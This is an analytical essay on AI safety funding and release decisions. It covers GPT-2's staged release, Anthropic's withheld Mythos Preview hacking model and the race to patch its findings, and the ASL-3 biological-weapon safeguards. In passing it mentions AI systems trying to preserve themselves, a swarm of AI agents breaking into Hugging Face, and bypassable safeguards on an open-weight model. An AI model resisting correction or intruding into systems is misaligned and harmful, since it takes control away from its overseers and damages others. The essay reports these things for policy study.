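The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, held a competition for AI safety research grants in 2015 and funded 37 projects. Open Philanthropy contributed $1.186 million. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* reviewed the results a year and a half after the projects began. Open Philanthropy's programme officer thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and probably would not have happened without the competition. Eight grants went to people or groups in the effective altruism movement who might well have done similar work anyway. Six more went to policy and strategy projects that Open Philanthropy probably would not have chosen.

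The review also raised the concern that some academics might relabel their existing research as safety research to get the money. Such grants make a field look larger without adding much work to it. The competition had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops by then, but those figures are little evidence of whether AI became safer. Open Philanthropy mostly avoided naming projects to protect reputations, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which lines of research succeeded.

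Eight years later, Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, called the organisation's early view of AI and its investments in building the field "very prescient". It committed roughly $50 million to technical research projects in 2024, but he thinks it should have expanded this funding sooner. It had struggled to hire senior staff, and its earlier technical grants had produced disappointing returns. It was then slow to notice that better AI models had changed those returns, because researchers could now test predicted dangers, such as AI systems trying to preserve themselves, on real models.

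Berger was assessing his own organisation, so his admission of a mistake is more credible than his praise. His account fits Ord's advice fairly well, since building the field early seems to have been useful and much of the early technical research was not. It also shows how a funder with good reasons to wait can end up acting late. Open Philanthropy might have moved faster if it had named a trigger in advance, such as the first AI model to show one of the predicted failures. It would still have needed people to run the programme, and its search for a senior outsider with long experience in technical safety failed.

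Some of the people and organisations Coefficient Giving supported were ready when others needed them. After a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, in July 2026, OpenAI turned to two main outside groups. One was Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving had helped to start (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, who runs the funder's AI governance programme, credits most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people who worked for years, mostly out of public view. His examples include government AI safety institutes and export controls on chips. These took so long that someone who started only after ChatGPT appeared in 2022 would have had little time to contribute.

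Later funding is a weaker sign of success. Manifund's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* counts its early support for the research group Timaeus as a strong result, partly because the group went on to raise much more money. That funding is good evidence that the group grew, but it does not show that the research works, and other donors may have been following Manifund's lead.

The grant to OpenAI was one of the largest and is the hardest to judge. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI $30 million over three years, about 25 times its contribution to the 2015 competition (Open Philanthropy, 2017). In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and helped oversee its safety work. The money may have bought useful influence at an early stage, but it also supported an organisation that released ChatGPT five years later and intensified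 commercial competition in AI. If the grant brought dangerous AI closer, that harm must be weighed against any benefit from the board seat, and nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without the money or Karnofsky's involvement.

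## Two AI models withheld from release, GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

In 2019 OpenAI held back the language model GPT-2 because it expected people to misuse it. In 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, which had already found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Both companies wanted to give other people time to prepare. The two cases allow a rough comparison between withholding a model because of a forecast and withholding one after a dangerous capability has been demonstrated.

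### How OpenAI released GPT-2

GPT-2 could write several realistic paragraphs from an opening line. OpenAI announced it in February 2019. The company had trained four versions of different sizes but published only the smallest, partly because it feared that people would use the largest to produce fake news. AI researchers normally shared their models, and Synced (2019) called the decision unusual.

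OpenAI released the other versions over the next nine months. Researchers at Cornell University, one of four outside partners, asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger ones.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | No figure |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

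In another Cornell survey, 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained the model further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and showed that it could then write propaganda for each ideology. Researchers at the University of Oregon designed tests for bias, and others at the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could recognise GPT-2's writing after the model had been trained further.

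OpenAI also built a detector, which recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but it had estimated in August that a usable detector would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. If 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written and a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds, it will catch 95 of the machine-written articles and wrongly flag 495 of the human-written ones.

In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code written to do this and no actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

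Other developers caught up quickly. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version more than five times as large. Some developers copied OpenAI's caution. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, for example, built a similar model called GROVER and at first withheld the large versions. But by November others had released models larger than GPT-2.

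The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described a largely negative reaction among academic language researchers. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to attract media attention. VentureBeat reports another complaint, that secrecy hurt scientists who could not afford to replicate the work. The replications strengthen that complaint, because if several well-funded groups could build their own GPT-2 within six months, withholding it mainly kept it from people with less money.

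### A false alarm or a rehearsal

OpenAI began the staged release of GPT-2 as a precaution, but by November larger models were available, and withholding GPT-2 could no longer prevent much misuse. OpenAI explained that it had kept to its schedule to give others "a test case of a full staged release process", which it hoped would help the developers of more powerful models.

OpenAI was probably too pessimistic about the harm GPT-2 itself would do. Still, the episode is better described as a rehearsal that imposed little burden than as a false alarm, which requires a burdensome response. Some researchers waited nine months for a model, and OpenAI attracted some ridicule. OpenAI could also end the delay at any time, whereas it could never have recalled a published model. Even a small chance of serious misuse can justify a precaution that imposes so little burden and is so easy to reverse.

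As a rehearsal, though, GPT-2's staged release left out the hardest part, deciding not to release. OpenAI said in August that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model could change its plans, but it did not say what finding or how much misuse would be enough. In November it treated the small rise in credibility, from 6.72 to 6.91, as a reason to be more comfortable releasing the largest version. The rise from the 355-million-parameter version to the largest was more than four times as large, and a developer who compares each model only with the previous one can overlook a total increase of that kind.

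The observation period was also short. OpenAI released the full model less than three months after the 774-million-parameter version, so a group that was slow to adopt the smaller model would have gone unnoticed.

### Whether false alarms weaken later warnings

A false alarm could also do harm later if people remember it and ignore a real warning. In the first worked example, preparing costs 10 and averts a loss of 100. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a later danger with another 100 at stake, and that a false alarm now makes people ten percentage points less likely to respond to it. The false alarm then adds an expected loss of 5, which raises the break-even probability from 10% to 15/105, or about 14%. If the false alarm makes people only one percentage point less likely to respond, the break-even probability barely rises.

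About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, but the proportion varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used that variation in a statistical model to estimate how false alarms affected deaths and injuries from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Where the proportion of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a comparable tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. False alarms had about as large an effect as warning time, so forecasters could not expect to save lives by catching more tornadoes if doing so also meant more false alarms.

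This is the strongest evidence that false alarms do harm, but Simmons and Sutter inferred people's behaviour from the casualties. Surveys that asked people about their behaviour have produced conflicting results. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor and colleagues, 2015) found that people were less likely to protect themselves in counties with more false alarms. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern states and found no such relationship. The respondents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

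In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Making false alarms slightly less common did not significantly change how often people followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both their compliance and their decisions. That finding seems the most useful for AI. A developer who gives a 10% chance of serious misuse has told people it probably won't happen, so they should lose less trust in the next warning if it doesn't.

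The tornado results apply only loosely to AI. Residents receive many similar tornado warnings and soon learn whether each was right, while governments receive few warnings about AI, and these concern different dangers. It is also hard to show that the GPT-2 announcement made anyone dismiss a later warning. Critics were calling it hype within a day, before anyone could know whether the danger was real, so their scepticism was not a response to a false alarm. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that most policymakers were hard to persuade in later years, but he attributes this to AI still looking like an ordinary consumer technology.

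Mythos Preview met with the same suspicion. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) compiled the public evidence on that question. But large companies and several governments took the model seriously within weeks. If GPT-2 did damage AI companies' credibility, a demonstration was enough to overcome the damage. The damage would matter more for warnings that come before a demonstration.

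### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and did not offer it to the public. The model could find flaws in software and work out how to exploit them, mostly without human help. Experts had reviewed the software for decades without finding some of these flaws. Attackers could use the same skill, and Anthropic had no safeguards strong enough to stop them.

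Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to defenders first. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It argued that similar abilities would soon spread to developers who might not be careful with them.

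Earlier measurements had shown the direction of progress but not the size of the next step. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023 and had seen rapid gains up to February 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* still counts Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April, among the largest jumps the institute has observed. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

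Google DeepMind's case for deferring some safety work relies partly on weaker forms of a capability appearing before the dangerous one. That happened with Mythos Preview, since Opus 4.6 could already find flaws, but the earlier model gave only about two months' notice. Anyone who waited for the weaker form before hiring security staff would have started too late.

Mozilla was among the better prepared. It had begun using AI to look for flaws in February, and on 21 April it shipped fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) reports that this took more than 100 developers about two months. Pancake is the pseudonym of a programmer who maintains radare2, a program of over a million lines, almost alone and as a hobby. Pancake had already fixed everything that an OpenAI tool found in radare2 earlier in the year. In October pancake asked Anthropic to scan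 it, and about two weeks later received 372 reports, none of which looked like a false positive. The project's policy is to fix and publish any known flaw within 24 hours.

### How fast defenders repaired the flaws

Within a month or so, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) shows how few of those flaws had got as far as a repair:

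| Stage, by 22 May 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software |
|---|---|
| Reported by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Sent to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include some that Anthropic sent unchecked because maintainers had asked for them directly. Other maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports and needed time to write patches.

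Anthropic put the average repair time for a serious flaw at two weeks, which is hard to reconcile with a patch rate of 14%. Some reports were very recent, and Anthropic thinks it missed some patches. The average is also likely to be too low if it covers only finished repairs, because the slowest ones are not yet included. If one maintainer takes a week and another takes a year, an average calculated after a month will be one week.

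By that date, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of every severity to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). When Garrity (2026) checked again about five months after the launch, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws out of 26,153 findings, but its detailed ledger listed only 202.

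Even the higher figure implies about 22 patches a week since May. Anthropic estimated in May that its findings by then would include nearly 3,900 real flaws of high or critical severity. At that pace, maintainers would have needed about three more years to patch those flaws, even if they patched nothing else.

That estimate may exaggerate the danger. Garrity, who works for a company that sells information about software flaws, found that Anthropic's model rated 91.5% of a set of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%. Garrity also cites the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, who received five findings and confirmed one as a real vulnerability. Pancake's 372 reports were much better. Quality evidently varies between projects, so somebody has to check each report.

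Companies repaired their own software faster than open-source projects did. In three weeks, business customers used another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. Later, in October, Anthropic introduced a free scanner that sends open-source maintainers reports with proposed fixes (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). GitHub and Microsoft ran a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

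### The adaptation buffer

Defenders had to make these repairs before attackers got a similar model. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period the adaptation buffer. The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* briefly defines it as the time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability.

Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* why the buffer is temporary. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls fast. A government that wanted to keep a dangerous ability out of reach forever would have to watch more and more people with ordinary computers, and would probably fail anyway. Toner would instead use the time to strengthen defences, and thinks a short delay in releasing open models helps because it lengthens the buffer.

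One way to estimate the buffer is to measure how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

| Who measured it | Open-weight model | Lag in hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Several | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| US government testers, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
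| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The US figure comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, to be similar to Opus 4.6. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, with closed models on an index of several tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about four months for AI abilities in general, so the lag in hacking appears to be somewhat longer.

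If open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months, as Epoch AI estimates, one would have matched Mythos Preview between early October and early November. Anthropic thinks it happened sooner. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic's researchers, describes the model as having strong abilities of the same kind, with safeguards that simple techniques could usually get around. The headline of Abdullahi (2026), *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, puts it only near Mythos Preview. If Epoch AI's lag is counted back from the release of GLM-5.3, that model was level with closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's finding and Epoch AI's estimate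 can both be right, since a model may be close on one kind of task and further behind on average. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI, which does not, had called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

Mosca's inequality, which tests whether encryption will be replaced in time, can be adapted to this problem. The software industry conventionally allows 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and about 45 days after a patch for users to install it. A flaw that takes the full 135 days will be patched in time only if its finder reports it at least 135 days before attackers get the model. If the buffer before then is 200 days, the finder has 65 days to report it. If the buffer ended when GLM-5.3's weights came out, after roughly 143 days, the finder had about a week. On 22 May, day 45, Anthropic had yet to report 827 confirmed serious flaws to maintainers.

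Many flaws take less than 135 days to fix, and an attacker will not find every flaw that Anthropic found. But the buffer was much shorter for most defenders than for the launch partners. On 2 June, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. They had less than three months before the open-weight model GLM-5.3 came out. Lone maintainers such as pancake could not ask for a free scan until October, after GLM-5.3's release.

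Anthropic overestimated how much time defenders had. On 2 June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months. Anthropic later assessed that the first such model without meaningful safeguards had arrived in under three months, so a defender who had planned around the forecast would have been late.

Publishing a fix can help attackers, since the code change shows where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could use published Firefox fixes to build working attacks in under two days, while browsers typically update once a week. The same approach failed against Google's Chrome. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, describes proposing a fix in public and seeing attackers probe for the flaw minutes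 later. The useful preparation here is to delay publishing fixes and get them to users faster, which depends less on how many flaws anyone finds.

### What the delays were worth

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that progress in open-weight models had overtaken the debate about restricting Mythos Preview. That is a good objection to keeping such a model secret indefinitely, but a much weaker one to a five-month delay, during which Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws before attackers could download a comparable model. Z.ai seems to have seen some value in delay too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards and gave selected security partners access first. Anthropic says it takes about two weeks to patch one serious flaw.

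OpenAI's nine-month delay was longer, but defenders could do less during it. They could not change people's willingness to believe a convincing article, and the detectors were not accurate enough to use alone. Anthropic's partners could work through a list of specific flaws. They knew what to repair because of a demonstration, and a forecast in 2019 could not have given them that information.

Funders and governments could still have learned from a forecast that someone would need to make the repairs. Toner's other suggestion for lengthening the buffer is to predict dangerous abilities earlier, so that defenders can start before anyone demonstrates them. Following that advice could have meant paying more people to maintain open-source software, which would have been useful even if the forecast was wrong. Anthropic announced its $4 million for open-source security groups on the same day as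 the model. New maintainers take time to learn a large program, so few people hired with that money could have been much help by late August.

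## Safeguards against biological weapons switched on before proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, mainly to stop people from using it to make biological weapons. Anthropic had no proof that the model could help much with this, but could not rule it out after testing. Mythos Preview later demonstrated its hacking ability by finding real software flaws, which developers could then repair, but nobody can safely run an equivalent demonstration for a biological weapon.

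Anthropic was following an if-then commitment. The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards.

### From a threat to a safeguard

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, works through an example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The example starts with the threat that an AI model could replace an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such weapons, and very few of those want to, but the model would give expert help to anyone who asked.

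The developer then has to define how much help from a model is too much. Karnofsky imagines a malicious person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model would cross his threshold if its advice gave that person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

The ideal test, asking some novices to build the weapon with the model and others without it, is out of the question. Researchers can instead give novices laboratory tasks of similar difficulty using a harmless organism, but that is slow and expensive. Most developers rely on quicker tests, such as questions about biology. These are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably below the threshold, but a model that passes may be below it too.

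Because the tests are imperfect, a developer can leave a safety margin by acting when a model seems to be approaching the threshold. It must then prevent users from getting the dangerous advice, even with a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets round a model's restrictions. It must also prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone who has them can remove the restrictions. A developer that cannot do both should not release or even store the model, so it would probably have to pause development when the warning signs appear.

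People who disagree about when a capability will arrive can still agree on such a commitment. Someone who thinks it is decades away expects the developer to pay for little more than the tests, because most of the cost is postponed until evidence makes the capability more probable.

By 2024 three companies had detailed frameworks of this kind. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. OpenAI graded models from "low" to "critical" in four risk categories, and would not release a model that still scored above "medium" after safeguards. Google DeepMind defined critical capability levels but chose the safeguards case by case. Some laws instead set thresholds by the computing power used to train a model.

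### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards were meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed a model to keep the weaker ASL-2 safeguards only if it was "sufficiently far away" from having that ability.

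Anthropic judged that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, met this condition but that a later one soon might not. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to apply the safeguards to its next leading model whether or not that model had been shown to need them. It wanted to have the safeguards ready in time and to start finding their faults.

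One of the tests measured "uplift", or how much a model improves people's performance. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had ordinary internet resources, and other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, and the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%.

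The table sets out some of the results in Anthropic's system card, the document that describes a model's tests.

| Test | Limits set in advance | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the control score; significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Virology task 1 | Below 50% rules the capability out; above 80% points to it | 83% | 55% |
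| Virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge | Concern if better than experts on 27 of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |

Opus 4's uplift in the planning trial was below the acceptable limit, and every participant made critical errors. But the groups were small, and if the control group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been about 2.9 times, just over the limit. Outside experts also found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, although it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

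Anthropic made the decision by judging the results of all the tests together. Sonnet 4 scored between the limits on both virology tasks, so those tests did not rule out the capability for it either, yet Anthropic released it under ASL-2. Its results on other tests were clearly weaker. A test of virology questions with images could no longer distinguish between the models, because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the human experts.

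OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the agent as having "high" biological and chemical capability and applied the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. That month, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial comparing people with and without a model's help for only one of seven companies, Anthropic.

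### Where the burden of proof falls

Under a rule that waits for a demonstration, a developer can release a model with ordinary safeguards until someone shows that it is dangerous. The "cannot rule out" rule instead requires stronger safeguards unless the developer can show that the model is safe enough without them, so the developer must turn them on even when the tests are inconclusive.

Suppose one company applies safeguards unless the chance that a model has crossed the threshold is below 5%, and another waits until the chance is above 95%. If the tests leave a 20% chance, only the first company acts. By the simple break-even formula, its rule suits safeguards that cost 5% of the loss they would avert if the model had crossed the threshold. The second company's rule makes sense only if the safeguards cost nearly as much as that loss. The loss has to be weighted by the chance of an attack,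 since most people would never attempt one. For example, if a model over the threshold creates a 1% chance of an attack that does 10,000 units of damage, safeguards that always work avert an expected loss of 100 units.

Something close to the "cannot rule out" rule is therefore reasonable for a low-burden filter meant to help prevent a pandemic, but a pause of several years needs stronger evidence. Taken literally, the rule would also be impossible to satisfy because, as Karnofsky acknowledges, nobody can completely rule out a dangerous capability. It would then resemble the strong precautionary principle that Sunstein criticises. Anthropic's phrase "sufficiently far away" avoids this problem but lets the company decide how far is sufficient.

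A developer also has more reason to improve its tests if it must show that its model is safe than if it can wait for proof of danger. That incentive weakens if the required safeguards are very expensive, because the developer then also gains from interpreting the results in its own favor.

Anthropic's decision was easier to justify because it was reversible. In *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company said it could remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

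### What the safeguards cost

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers to block a narrow range of harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons. They make Claude more expensive to run and sometimes block legitimate work.

Anthropic described the extra computing as "moderate". *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper its researchers published earlier in 2025, reports that a research version of the safeguards increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic reported far fewer mistaken refusals from the version it released.

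An average over all users can hide a large burden on biologists, who probably bear most of the mistakes because most people never ask about viruses. Anthropic lets vetted organisations apply for exemptions, which helps an established laboratory more than a student or a small company. No figure is available for delayed or abandoned research, so the total burden is uncertain.

The safeguards also took up the time of people across the company. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who joined Anthropic in January 2025, says he thinks the company would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak without the policy, but he is unsure that the result was worth all the effort. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make large files such as model weights harder to steal. Karnofsky worries that this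 emphasis on weights drew attention away from more ordinary security work.

Anthropic (2026) later judged that it had applied the ASL-3 safeguards at "reasonable costs". This is the company's own assessment, but it had little reason to understate the burden, because it was then explaining why it could not promise much more demanding safeguards.

### The trial with 153 novices

The planning trial could not show whether people would succeed in a laboratory, which takes practical skill as well as a good plan. A month after Anthropic's decision, Ho and Berg asked whether such tests measure the danger at all, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on that question.

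Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless stand-in. All participants could search the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Opus 4, without safety classifiers. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions, and nobody taught them the techniques.

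The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the other 76 (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The AI group did better on some other measures. In cell growing, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though this difference also fell just short of significance. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

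So few people finished that the trial was too small to show much about the main measure. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial would find no significant difference 64% of the time if the models doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if they made no difference. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should therefore lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. If they had instead thought a tripling and no effect equally likely, the probability of a tripling should fall from 50% to about 22%. The trial is fair evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

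The result also covers only part of the problem. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they had 156 hours, whereas Karnofsky's imagined attacker has six months. Many in the AI group made limited use of the models. 40% of that group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. More practised users might have gained more. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

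### Whether the decision was a false alarm

The trial makes it more likely that Opus 4 was below the threshold and that ASL-2 would have been enough. That alone does not make the decision a false alarm, because Anthropic had forecast only that a model might soon cross the threshold, and it needed time to make the safeguards work.

Later models have moved further in that direction. *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's test results, describes a virology trial in which people working without a model scored 0.27 out of 1 and people with Mythos Preview scored up to 0.68. Those with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those with the earlier Opus 4.6. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as able to help make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but not new ones, and gave it the same ASL-3 safeguards as Claude Opus 4.8.

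That judgement is still partly precautionary, so it does not prove that the threat has arrived. In February 2026, nine months after Anthropic decided it could no longer show that the risk was low, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. The 2025 decision was probably early and might prove unnecessary. But its known drawbacks were modest, and Anthropic had working safeguards when it released more capable models.

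Waiting for the laboratory trial would have gained little. Its results appeared about nine months after Opus 4 was released and did not settle the question even for the models of 2025. Anthropic describes this as a general problem, since more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

### How the commitments changed

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development or release if it could not provide the required safeguards, but the company replaced that commitment in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

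| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do itself | What it recommends for every leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical training | Keep or improve the ASL-3 safeguards | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help with new weapons that replaces scarce, world-leading experts | Extend safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | Make a similar case for well-funded attackers, probably with much stronger security |

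Anthropic gave two main reasons. Its tests had left models in a "zone of ambiguity", which was enough to justify its own precautions but not to persuade governments or other companies. A single company might also be unable to provide the safeguards for more capable models. Karnofsky, who led the revision, reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no way to protect models from state-backed attackers in that time without something like a pause.

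He opposes a pause by Anthropic alone, partly because others would probably see it as crying wolf. Rivals' behaviour also affects how much a safeguard is worth. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 and would avert a loss of 100, but four-fifths of attackers could switch to another company's unprotected model. The safeguard would then avert only 20, and the break-even probability would rise from 10% to 50%.

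The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises Anthropic for abandoning earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post argued that a company has made no commitment if it can change the terms whenever they become inconvenient. Some said that Anthropic employees had told them the policy was binding. Karnofsky replies that he always expected large revisions and that his earlier writing allowed for exceptions when competitors did not follow similar rules. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that, on balance, admitting the constraints is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow.

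The critics are right that outsiders now have less to rely on. A promise to pause is most valuable when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it faced that situation. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which it already had and could afford. If-then commitments have therefore worked best at getting a company to prepare safeguards it can afford, and there is much less evidence that they can make a company pause.

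### Thresholds without warning time

A threshold sets off a response without anyone having to predict when a model will reach it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes tests under this system as "tripwires rather than forecasts". Tripwires are useful when forecasts are unreliable, but they give little or no lead time. If a safeguard takes two years to build and the tests give three months' warning, the developer has to stop for 21 months or go ahead without it.

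A safety margin helps only if it is wide enough to cover the gain from one model to the next. In the planning trial, Sonnet 3.7 gave an uplift of 1.53 times on the updated grading, and Opus 4, released about three months later, gave 2.53 times. Anthropic, which had used a forecast alongside its threshold, was ready because it had been hiring and building classifiers before any model came close to that threshold.

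Mengesha and colleagues are more concerned about governments. A company's threshold prompts that company to act but does not give a government the staff or legal powers to handle an emergency. They propose capability-based planning, which military and disaster planners already use. "Capability" here means something a government can do, such as shutting down a dangerous model. Planners imagine many crises and look for capabilities that would help in a large share of them, without first deciding which crisis is most likely.

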